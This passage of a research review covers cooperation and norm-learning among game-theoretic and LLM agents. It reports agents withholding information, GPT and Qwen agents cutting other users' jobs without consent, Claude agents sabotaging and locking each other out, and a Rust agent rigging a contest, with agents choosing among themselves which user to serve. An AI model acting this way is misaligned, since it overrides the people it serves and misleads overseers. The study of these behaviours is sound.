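In the timeout game, if either player defects in the good state, the pair moves to the poor state for one round and then returns whatever they do. Uninformed players can sustain cooperation only with a policy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After one player defects, both therefore defect for one round and then cooperate again. The model weights future and present rounds equally, so the first defector earns 1.8 + 0 = 1.8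 over the two rounds, while a player that keeps cooperating earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Defecting would be unprofitable only if b₁ were greater than 2c, but here b₁ is 1.8 and 2c is 2.

Informed players can punish for longer. When they return to the good state after a defection, they defect there as well, and they resume cooperating only in the poor round that follows. A player that cheats in the good state now earns 1.8 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 2.1 over four rounds, less than the 3.2 from cooperating throughout. Cheating is more tempting in the poor state, when the players are supposed to start cooperating again.

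| Choice in the poor state | This round | Next round | Round after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make up | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Defect again | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In symbols, making up is at least as good if (b₂ − c) + 2(b₁ − c) ≥ b₂ + (b₂ − c), which simplifies to

**2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.**

Here 2 × 1.8 − 1.3 = 2.3, which is more than 2, so cooperation is stable. As with grim trigger, the loss from punishment has to exceed the gain from cheating. In the simulations, informed populations consistently learned to cooperate, while uninformed ones mostly defected. This gap depends partly on the players' short memories, because a player that remembered more rounds could usually work out the state for itself.

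### When ignorance helps

Kleshnina and colleagues then changed the return rule so that the pair leaves the poor state only if at least one player cooperates there. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects once now earns 1.8 in the good state, 0 in the poor state while both defect, and 0.3 in the poor state when both resume cooperating. The total is 2.1, less than the 2.4 from three rounds of cooperation. Mutual defection keeps the pair in the poor state for an extra round, so uninformed players resume cooperating there without needing to know which state they are in. The condition for stability is again 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, but it now applies to players who don't know the state.

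Both populations mostly cooperated in this version, but the uninformed one cooperated more. Informed players can use win-stay, lose-shift too, but they can also use many policies that differ from it only in situations that hardly ever occur. These near-copies can spread by chance because they earn almost the same payoff, and some of them are easy to exploit.

Suppose a near-copy of the policy differs only in that it cooperates, instead of defecting, when its partner has just defected against it in the poor state and the pair is back in the good state. Among cooperators, this situation arises only after two mistakes in quick succession. A player that always defects averages 0.65 a round against the original policy, less than the 0.8 cooperators earn with each other. Against the near-copy it averages about 1.03, so defectors can spread once the near-copy is common. Uninformed players cannot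 adopt the near-copy's policy, because it depends on knowing the state.

Not knowing the state rarely helps players much. Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 rules under which the players' actions fix the next state with certainty. When players reliably copied successful strategies, information about the state made no difference under 21 of the rules and helped under a clear majority of the others. Ignorance had a sizeable advantage under only two rules, and only for some payoffs. Both of these rules return the pair to the good state after mutual cooperation. Information also usually helped in a search of 46,656 rules that allowed for chance.

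One exception is an environment that recovers slowly. If mutual cooperation restores the good state with a probability of only 0.2 per round, nearly all uninformed players settle on win-stay, lose-shift. Informed players often adopt a stricter version that stops cooperating if the state is still poor after a round of mutual cooperation, and this gives defectors a chance to spread. Kleshnina and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts when ignorance will help.

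### Learning agents with unreliable signals

In that model, either everyone knows the state or nobody does. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2022) gives each agent its own unreliable signal, and also studies pairs in which only one agent's signal is unreliable. It uses equations for the average behavior of Q-learning agents. In every round, two agents face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting the best reply to a defector. Each agent's signal of which game it faces is wrong with probability ν, and the agent treats the signal as true.

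Invented payoffs show why bad signals can help:

| One agent's payoff | Both cooperate | It defects, partner cooperates | It cooperates, partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

With perfect signals, the agents defect in every prisoner's dilemma and, at best, cooperate in every stag hunt, for an average of 2.5 each. With useless signals (ν = 0.5), they effectively play the average of the two games, in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and cooperating earns 5. When signals are noisy but still informative, an agent that sees "prisoner's dilemma" and has a cooperative partner can expect 7(1 − ν) + ν = 7 − 6ν from defecting, which is less than the 5 from cooperating once ν exceeds one third.

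Barfuss and Mann found such a threshold with their own payoffs. A little noise made both agents worse off because they still defected whenever they saw "prisoner's dilemma", which sometimes meant defecting in a stag hunt. Above a critical noise level, cooperating on either signal became stable, and agents that reached this outcome averaged 5 each, compared with about 2 under perfect observation. But from some starting policies, both agents still ended up defecting and earned nothing.

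The benefit disappeared when only one agent had a poor signal. When the noise was high, that agent cooperated in every round, while its well-informed partner defected in each prisoner's dilemma and averaged a payoff of more than 5. With the invented payoffs, the informed agent gets (7 + 5)/2 = 6 and the uninformed one gets (−2 + 5)/2 = 1.5.

| | B uninformed | B informed |
|---|---|---|
| **A uninformed** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 6 |
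| **A informed** | 6, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The choice of sensor is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better with a good sensor, whatever the other has, but both do worse when both have one than when neither does. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority may have to control the flow of information for shared uncertainty to keep agents cooperating.

The results differ from those for the timeout game mainly because agents can use their knowledge in different ways. Players in the timeout game remember the last round and use the state to time their punishments. Barfuss and Mann's agents do not remember earlier rounds in this game, so they cannot retaliate, and knowing which game they face only helps them choose when to defect.

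### Unwilling to help or unable to

A low team score doesn't show whether LLM agents refused to help one another or lacked the skill. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated the two explanations by automating one side of the exchange. Their test is easier than a social dilemma because agents lose nothing by helping.

Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each copy starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent can request pieces, send copies of its own pieces and submit finished tasks, all for free. It earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, but its instructions are to maximise the whole group's revenue. The obvious policy is to request pieces in one round and submit tasks in the next. Ten agents that each finish two tasks in each of the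 10 two-round cycles should complete about 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

In one condition, software sends every request an agent should make, so the agents only have to answer requests and submit tasks. In another, software answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to make requests and submit tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's score.

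| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was poor at making them and finishing tasks. The o3 agents did nearly everything right when they didn't have to answer requests. Their private reasoning suggests they were unwilling to help, since 39.3% of their notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it. One agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

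The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Without automation, its agents truthfully answered about 95% of requests, yet their score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Extra requests shouldn't lower the score of agents that are willing to help, so the volume of automatic messages may have changed how the agents behaved. A low score in that column therefore doesn't prove that a model refuses to help.

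Yadav and colleagues also tested simple remedies. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task paid, nearly tripled o3's output. Telling agents exactly what to do (request what they need, send what others request, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Yadav and colleagues present written procedures as a remedy for lack of skill, but GPT-5-mini had scored 95% when it only had to ask and submit, so perhaps its agents had not taken "cooperate" to mean "answer every request". Hiding other agents' revenue, along with public messages and each agent's earlier notes, helped several weaker models but cut Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

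These models date from 2025. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests newer ones in games where cooperating means giving up some reward and each agent sees only its own reward. In one game, five agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody spends time cleaning. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." An agent that does this can't tell how many of its apples grew because others cleaned. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most, and its split of the rewards was among the most even. In a second game, where agents harvest a common resource, every other model did about as badly as a purely greedy policy. No model fully solved either game.

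### One agent per user or one agent for all

Agents that work for different people have a reason to put their own user first. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
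- Programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all of them.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so somebody has to move a routine appointment.
- Friends place a group order or make a booking, and one of them has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

For the first two settings, the scores below are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The team agents could message one another.

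| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group-order setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that shared the computing budget without a message channel reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

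A coordinator differs from a team in two ways: it serves everyone, and it sees every request. The clinic results suggest that missing information explains only part of the gap. In one version, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that the Opus 5 team failed, some agent had all the facts by the end. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all at its last action but still didn't make the booking. Opus 5 agents often chose a later day rather than move somebody's routine appointment. Opus 5 teams also did better without direct messages than with them (81.0% against 69.5% in the runs available for both), although they could still read shared patient notes.

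In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models overstepped instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the budget could not cover every job and some had to be cut. Someone who looks only at the group score can therefore miss that some agents overrode other agents' users.

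In the group orders, the agent placing the order often did so before it had seen the special request. The request was sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the check and 45.5% of reruns without it.

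Other remedies gave agents clearer responsibilities. Adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator's score on the computing budget. In the clinic, telling agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts from any caller and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%. This was also higher than the coordinator's score, but the coordinator did not receive the extra instructions.

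### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Instructions work only if agents follow them even against their own interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the game so that cooperating could benefit even a selfish agent. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In the unchanged games, the modern models defected nearly every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

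One of the dilemmas was a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. The researchers tested four kinds of mechanism, which work as follows in that game:

- **Repetition.** The same two agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what both did in the last three. An agent that cheats gains 1 now but risks losing its partner's cooperation later.
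- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A cheat may find that later partners defect against it, even though it never harmed them.
- **Mediation.** Each agent can let a mediator act for it. A good mediator announces that it will cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. If A delegates, B gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself.
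- **Contract.** The agents agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose a defector must pay the other agent 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2 instead of the 1 from mutual defection, when the payments cancel out. Cooperation is now better whatever the other agent does.

The agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational agents, although constant defection remains an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can do so only if future rounds are likely enough. The proof of the strongest result for reputation uses records that include the partner's past partners.

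In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average over all pairings | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | Not measured |
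| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, switching removes the cooperative models because other models exploit them. When one of these mechanisms is in place, switching mainly removes the models that handle it badly.

Reputation did worst of the four. A partner's record may show a defection without showing whether the partner was cheating or punishing someone else for cheating. In theory, the records of past partners help to tell these apart, but they didn't help the models. The difference between the two versions of reputation is within the margin of error. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They don't seem to have used the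 records as the theory assumes.

*CoopEval*'s agents knew every payoff and received accurate records. A contract between the two farms that share a covered well would be harder to enforce, because low water might be caused by heavy pumping or by a dry season. The same uncertainty would make it harder to know when to retaliate in repeated play. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that these mechanisms can support collusion at other people's expense. Enforced rules against price collusion are meant to make that kind of collusion unprofitable.

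### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic studied a conflict in which the agents did not know one another's instructions. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour runs per model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage one another. From one agent's point of view, a colleague who replaces its work under orders looks much like an attacker. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

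- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, for instance to stand down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The final outcomes don't show that in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that these more capable models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively.

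In successful runs, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many apologised in notes or commit messages, undid the damage and asked a human to step in. This suggests that learning the others' aims helped, although Anthropic didn't test this by telling some agents about the conflict in advance. Communication doesn't always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

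Some Mythos 5 agents devised a contest in which they would write the program in each language and keep the fastest version. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. After it won, the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript conceded and abandoned their instructions. The contest ended the conflict, but the agents had decided among themselves which user's request to fulfil.

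## Inferring rules that nobody has stated

The contracts and mediators in *CoopEval* worked because every agent could read them. Groups also have norms, which are rules of conduct that most of their agents follow, whether or not anyone has written them down. A newcomer has to infer the unwritten ones from what the others do. This is hard because, when everyone obeys, the newcomer never sees what happens to an agent that doesn't.

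### A game with rules to discover

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned this problem into a norm-augmented Markov game. It is a stochastic game in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms the group shares, and counts breaking one as a loss. The agent tries to maximise

payoff from the environment − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h),

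where the sum runs over every possible norm ν. P(ν) is the agent's current probability that the norm is in force, C(ν) is the cost it attaches to breaking the norm, and ν(h) is 1 if its history h breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. A Bayesian game also gives probabilities to unknown rules, but here the agents keep revising them as they watch one another.

The test environment is a simulated orchard beside a river. An apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, and each action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The map marks each agent's territory, and an agent's appearance shows its role: cleaner, farmer or egalitarian. An agent can physically take apples from someone else's land or leave the river dirty, so only a norm would stop it.

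The norms take two forms:

- **A prohibition** is a pair ⟨Prohib, Post⟩. Prohib gives the actions in question, and Post describes the result that makes them forbidden. For example, an agent may not move to a cell (Prohib) if the cell holds an apple and lies in another agent's territory (Post).
- **An obligation** is a triple ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩. Once Pre is true, the agent must make Post true within τ steps. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty and the agent looks like a cleaner (Pre), it must have cleaned the river (Post) within 20 steps (τ).

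Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate rules by combining features of the orchard. Some are sensible and others are absurd, such as "don't move while facing east". A newcomer initially gives each rule a probability of 0.05.

To act, an agent has to decide which uncertain rules to obey. Under thresholding, it obeys every rule it considers at least 95% likely and ignores the rest. Under sampling, it picks rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for 10 or 15 steps and then picks again, so it sometimes tries out a rule it doubts. The agent then plans by simulating future moves. Most of the time it looks for apples and counts each broken prohibition as a loss of 1, which cancels the value of an apple. When the condition for an obligation comes true, the agent stops collecting and looks for the way to fulfil it with the least loss. It handles multiple obligations in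 the order they arose.

### Updating on what others do

The newcomer learns rules by comparing how likely an observed action would be with and without each rule. It estimates these likelihoods by running its planner from the other agent's position. It expects the other agent to be more likely to choose actions to which the planner assigns a higher value.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.1 to the rule "do not take apples here". It calculates that others would avoid the apples with probability 0.95 if the rule held and 0.5 if it didn't. After five avoidances, Bayes' rule gives

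(0.1 × 0.95⁵) / (0.1 × 0.95⁵ + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.73.

Then somebody takes an apple, which has probability 0.05 if the rule holds and 0.5 if it doesn't:

(0.73 × 0.05) / (0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22.

| What the agent has seen | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 |
| One avoidance | 0.17 |
| Three avoidances | 0.43 |
| Five avoidances | 0.73 |
| Five avoidances and one taking | 0.22 |

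Each time an agent avoids the apples, the odds of the rule are multiplied by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each time an agent takes one, they are divided by 10. Offsetting one taken apple therefore requires four more avoidances. At a probability of 0.73, an agent that uses the 95% threshold would still take the apples, and it would need nine avoidances in a row to start obeying. Avoidance is evidence of the rule here only because an agent without the rule would often have taken an apple. Agents with no use for apples would leave them alone whether or not there was a rule.

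An exact update would have to compare every combination of rules, and 68 rules allow about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents instead update their belief in each rule separately, as though it were the only one in force.

### How quickly newcomers learn, and whether the rules last

In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules for 300 steps. The table shows averages over 13 runs. A rule counts as learned once the newcomer considers it at least 95% likely.

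| Part of the run completed | Real rules that the newcomer had learned | Learned rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

The newcomer learned most of the real rules quickly but also came to believe in many others. These averages imply that it ended up with about 13 rules, of which only four were real. Some of the extra rules were harmless because they followed from a real one. For example, an agent that must clean a river that is 30% dirty must also clean one that is 40% dirty. Other extra rules were mistakes. The newcomer often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so the newcomer never saw anyone move then. It also missed a real rule, that the farmer must pay the cleaner, giving it an average probability of only 0.4. The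 farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the farmer looked much like an agent with no duty to pay.

The rules did help the group. With all five in force, total rewards kept rising and few of the apple fields dried out. Without them, the fields dried out quickly.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave agents limited lifespans. When an agent in a group of six died, a newcomer with the same role and no knowledge of the rules replaced it. The prohibition against picking an area bare persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the groups eventually forgot every obligation, even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer could learn a prohibition from all five of the others, but could learn the duties of its role only from the one other agent that shared it. These agents also used sampling and picked new rules every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through,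 which gave newcomers even fewer examples. The loss may therefore be due more to this way of planning than to the nature of obligations in general.

In the last experiment, three agents started with no rules. By trying out possible rules and watching one another, they all came to believe in the same set within 300 steps, although many of those rules served no purpose.

### Learning from punishment by trial and error

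None of these agents could punish another. They obeyed rules because their designers had built in a penalty for breaking them. Agents without that penalty need another reason to obey. Punishment by other agents can provide one, and it also shows which behaviour the group rejects.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied agents that start with no list of rules and no model of their environment. Each agent can zap others nearby, and every agent learns of every zap. Each agent trains a neural network to predict from the current scene whether the group would punish the agent in view. It gets a bonus for zapping when the network predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. This strengthens weak early patterns of punishment, and agents learn to avoid whatever gets them zapped.

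Groups with this classifier did less free-riding and earned more reward, but they needed a great deal of training. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps and continued training the agents to about 450 million. When they kept training the classifier too, rewards rose early and then fell. This may be because once a group had suppressed an offence, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as an offence. Agents that learned only from the zaps they had witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those that learned from every zap.

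Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions of steps in Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, where 24 agents learned by trial and error which colour of berry to plant. The comparison overstates the Bayesian method's advantage, because its agents begin with a model of the orchard and a list that contains the right rules. Trial-and-error learners must also learn to see, move and aim, and their rules take shape only during training. Still, the gap shows how much an agent gains from knowing in advance what a rule could look like.

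### What the Bayesian learner takes for granted

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer sees all of the other agents' actions. If the agent in the worked example had missed the one taking, its belief in the rule would have stayed at 0.73 instead of falling to 0.22. Agents that break a rule often have a reason to hide it, so in practice a newcomer would probably miss violations more often than compliance.

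The newcomer also has a reasonably accurate model of the environment and of what others want. Suppose the apples in one corner are sour, so everyone avoids them 95% of the time whether or not there is a rule. Avoidance is then no evidence of a rule, and the probability that one exists should stay at 0.1. A newcomer that doesn't know about the taste will still assume that, without a rule, others would avoid the apples only 50% of the time. After five avoidances, it will raise the probability of a rule to 0.73, mistaking a shared habit for a rule.

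The newcomer's list of candidate rules must also include the true one. If the group forbids taking apples only in the morning and the list contains only an all-day ban, the newcomer will believe in the ban each morning and doubt it each afternoon. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the candidates, since it can express far more rules than anyone could list by hand.

Finally, the newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows the rules, so it doesn't have to estimate what each agent believes. This assumption fails when several agents are learning at once. If B avoids the apples only because it saw A do so, B's behaviour gives A no new information, but A will still count it as further evidence.

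### Telling a rule from a habit

Suppose every agent working on a codebase puts its tests in the same folder. They may do this because the testing tool looks only there, because they are copies of one model with the same habit, or because reviewers reject changes that put tests elsewhere. A new agent sees the same behaviour in all three cases, but other agents would object to its using a different folder only in the third case.

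*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for separating norms from other regularities. It uses "norm" more narrowly than most of the work here, because it requires agents to sustain the behaviour by rewarding or punishing one another.

1. Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. Does the uniformity disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? If it doesn't, and the group never maintained it that way in the past, it isn't a norm. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one water source simply because there is no other.
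3. Do similar groups settle on different behaviour? Trading firms pressed one another into ever faster connections between Chicago and New York, but every such market ends in the same race for speed, so Anagnou and Salge don't count it as a norm. Sharecropping contracts in India do vary. In a survey of more than 300 villages, nearly everyone within a village used the same terms for dividing the crop, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

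A researcher can run these tests in a simulation, but a newcomer usually can't switch off punishment or restart the group. It can instead watch what happens to agents that behave differently, or break the pattern once itself when the likely penalty is small. Neither method would work in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, because nobody there punishes anyone.

### How pointless and harmful rules take hold

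"Don't move while facing east" emerged in about 6 of the 13 runs that began without any rules, and "don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty" in about 8. An agent trying out the first rule stands still whenever it faces east. The others see this, assign the rule a higher probability and become more likely to try it themselves, which seems to confirm the rule to the first agent. All the agents assign a penalty to breaking rules, so the more they believe in this one, the less often any of them breaks it and shows that it is unnecessary. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a high enough penalty for violations can make any set of rules stable.

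Punishment can have the same effect. In one of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, berries grow faster when more of them are the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and the other half green, yet some groups settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those that don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. After that, an agent that plants red is punished, and its berries grow slowly because few others are red.

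Pointless rules can also help a group. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a game in which one kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison acts only 100 steps after an agent eats it. Agents struggle to connect the harm with the berry, so they benefit from a taboo that others enforce. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents learn to punish and obey faster and more reliably in the middle stages of training, probably because it gave them more practice. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) reports simulations in which groups with many pointless rules that took little effort to follow were less likely to collapse after a false alarm about how many members still punished violations, because each such rule gave members more chances to see that enforcement still worked.

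None of these methods takes into account whom a rule harms. If the sellers in a market never undercut one another, a newcomer could infer "do not undercut" the same way it inferred "do not take apples here", and by obeying the rule it would join their collusion.

### Language models as newcomers

LLM agents don't need a list of candidate rules, since they can put a guess into words. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they guess. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where 5 to 9 scripted agents follow a hidden rule. It has 200 steps to watch and act, and a red cross appears on any agent that breaks the rule. Afterwards the newcomer must complete new tasks using its final guess. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that models can't rely on customs learned in training. They cover where an agent may go (access), how or when it may move (procedure), how it must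 queue (coordination) and who may use which seat or door (allocation). The table shows the percentage of tests in which the newcomer finished its task without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
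| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person on each rule | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high when it knew the rule, so its main difficulty was working the rule out. The human figures are the best performance on each of a subset of 25 rules, so they show that the tasks are possible, not how well a typical person would do. Li and colleagues also trained a neural-network version of Q-learning for a million steps on each rule. It succeeded in only 8 to 13% of tests, even though it could master the tasks when there were no penalties.

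The models' guesses improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but revised its guess only when it was penalised itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the idea after a few such moves, because every real violation in NormGym brings a red cross. Fine-tuning a small model raised its score from 0 to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

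Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used a subtler punishment in *Reading the Room*. A small model joined two others to discuss exam questions, and they shared their reasoning only if its message followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that had only a record of the last ten discussions rarely learned the rule, even when a stronger model wrote its messages. A separate component that inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably.

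Then Wynn and colleagues gave the established members quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the real rule. One concluded that every message needed two symbols and the words "side" and "velmish", although only one of the symbols was required. Another test limited messages to 200 words and used long quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying and ran out of room. With the strongest model in the editing role, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half.

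In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an added quirk for the rule when tested on eight rules it had already mastered, though the quirk lowered its success on two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than Wynn and colleagues' newcomer. It also gets more specific feedback, since a red cross marks the offending move, whereas silence doesn't show the newcomer what was wrong with its message. A newcomer could still find out by leaving out one feature at a time and seeing whether the others reply.

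### Language models that form their own conventions

LLM agents can also develop conventions where none exist. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters but had no information about the group. In three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

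Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3% in their third. The bias came from how agents reacted to mismatches, so testing one agent without any history would not reveal it. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

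Agents that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention if they made up a large enough share of the group, from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. Where the required share is small, someone who controls a few agents might be able to change the conventions of a much larger group.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. The agents may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked all assumed they had a single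 partner. They argue that if agents had stuck with their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A remembered strategy, they add, would also not explain why a stubborn minority can overturn a convention that already works.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models recalled the group's outcome, but they may still have learned from their training data to repeat what works. That matters for using LLM agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less for predicting what the agents will do, because either way the group ends up with a convention that nobody chose and that tests of single agents don't predict.

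Agents can also write down rules that nobody enforces. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes the first season of *Emergence World*, a simulated town where LLM agents vote on their own laws. Nothing made the agents obey those laws. All ten agents in the Grok town died within four days, while all ten in the Gemini town survived despite conflict and property damage. Three agents survived in a town with a mix of models. Survival is only a rough guide to whether agents obeyed their laws, since all ten agents in the GPT-5-mini town also died, though there was little violence.

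## How pricing agents reach high prices

Pricing agents have reached high prices even when they all started at once, with no established pricing behavior to copy and no way to communicate. Researchers broadly agree that this happens in simulations, but they don't agree on why. An agent that joins a market where nobody undercuts could also learn to keep its price high by copying the other sellers.

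### The pricing game and the collusion index

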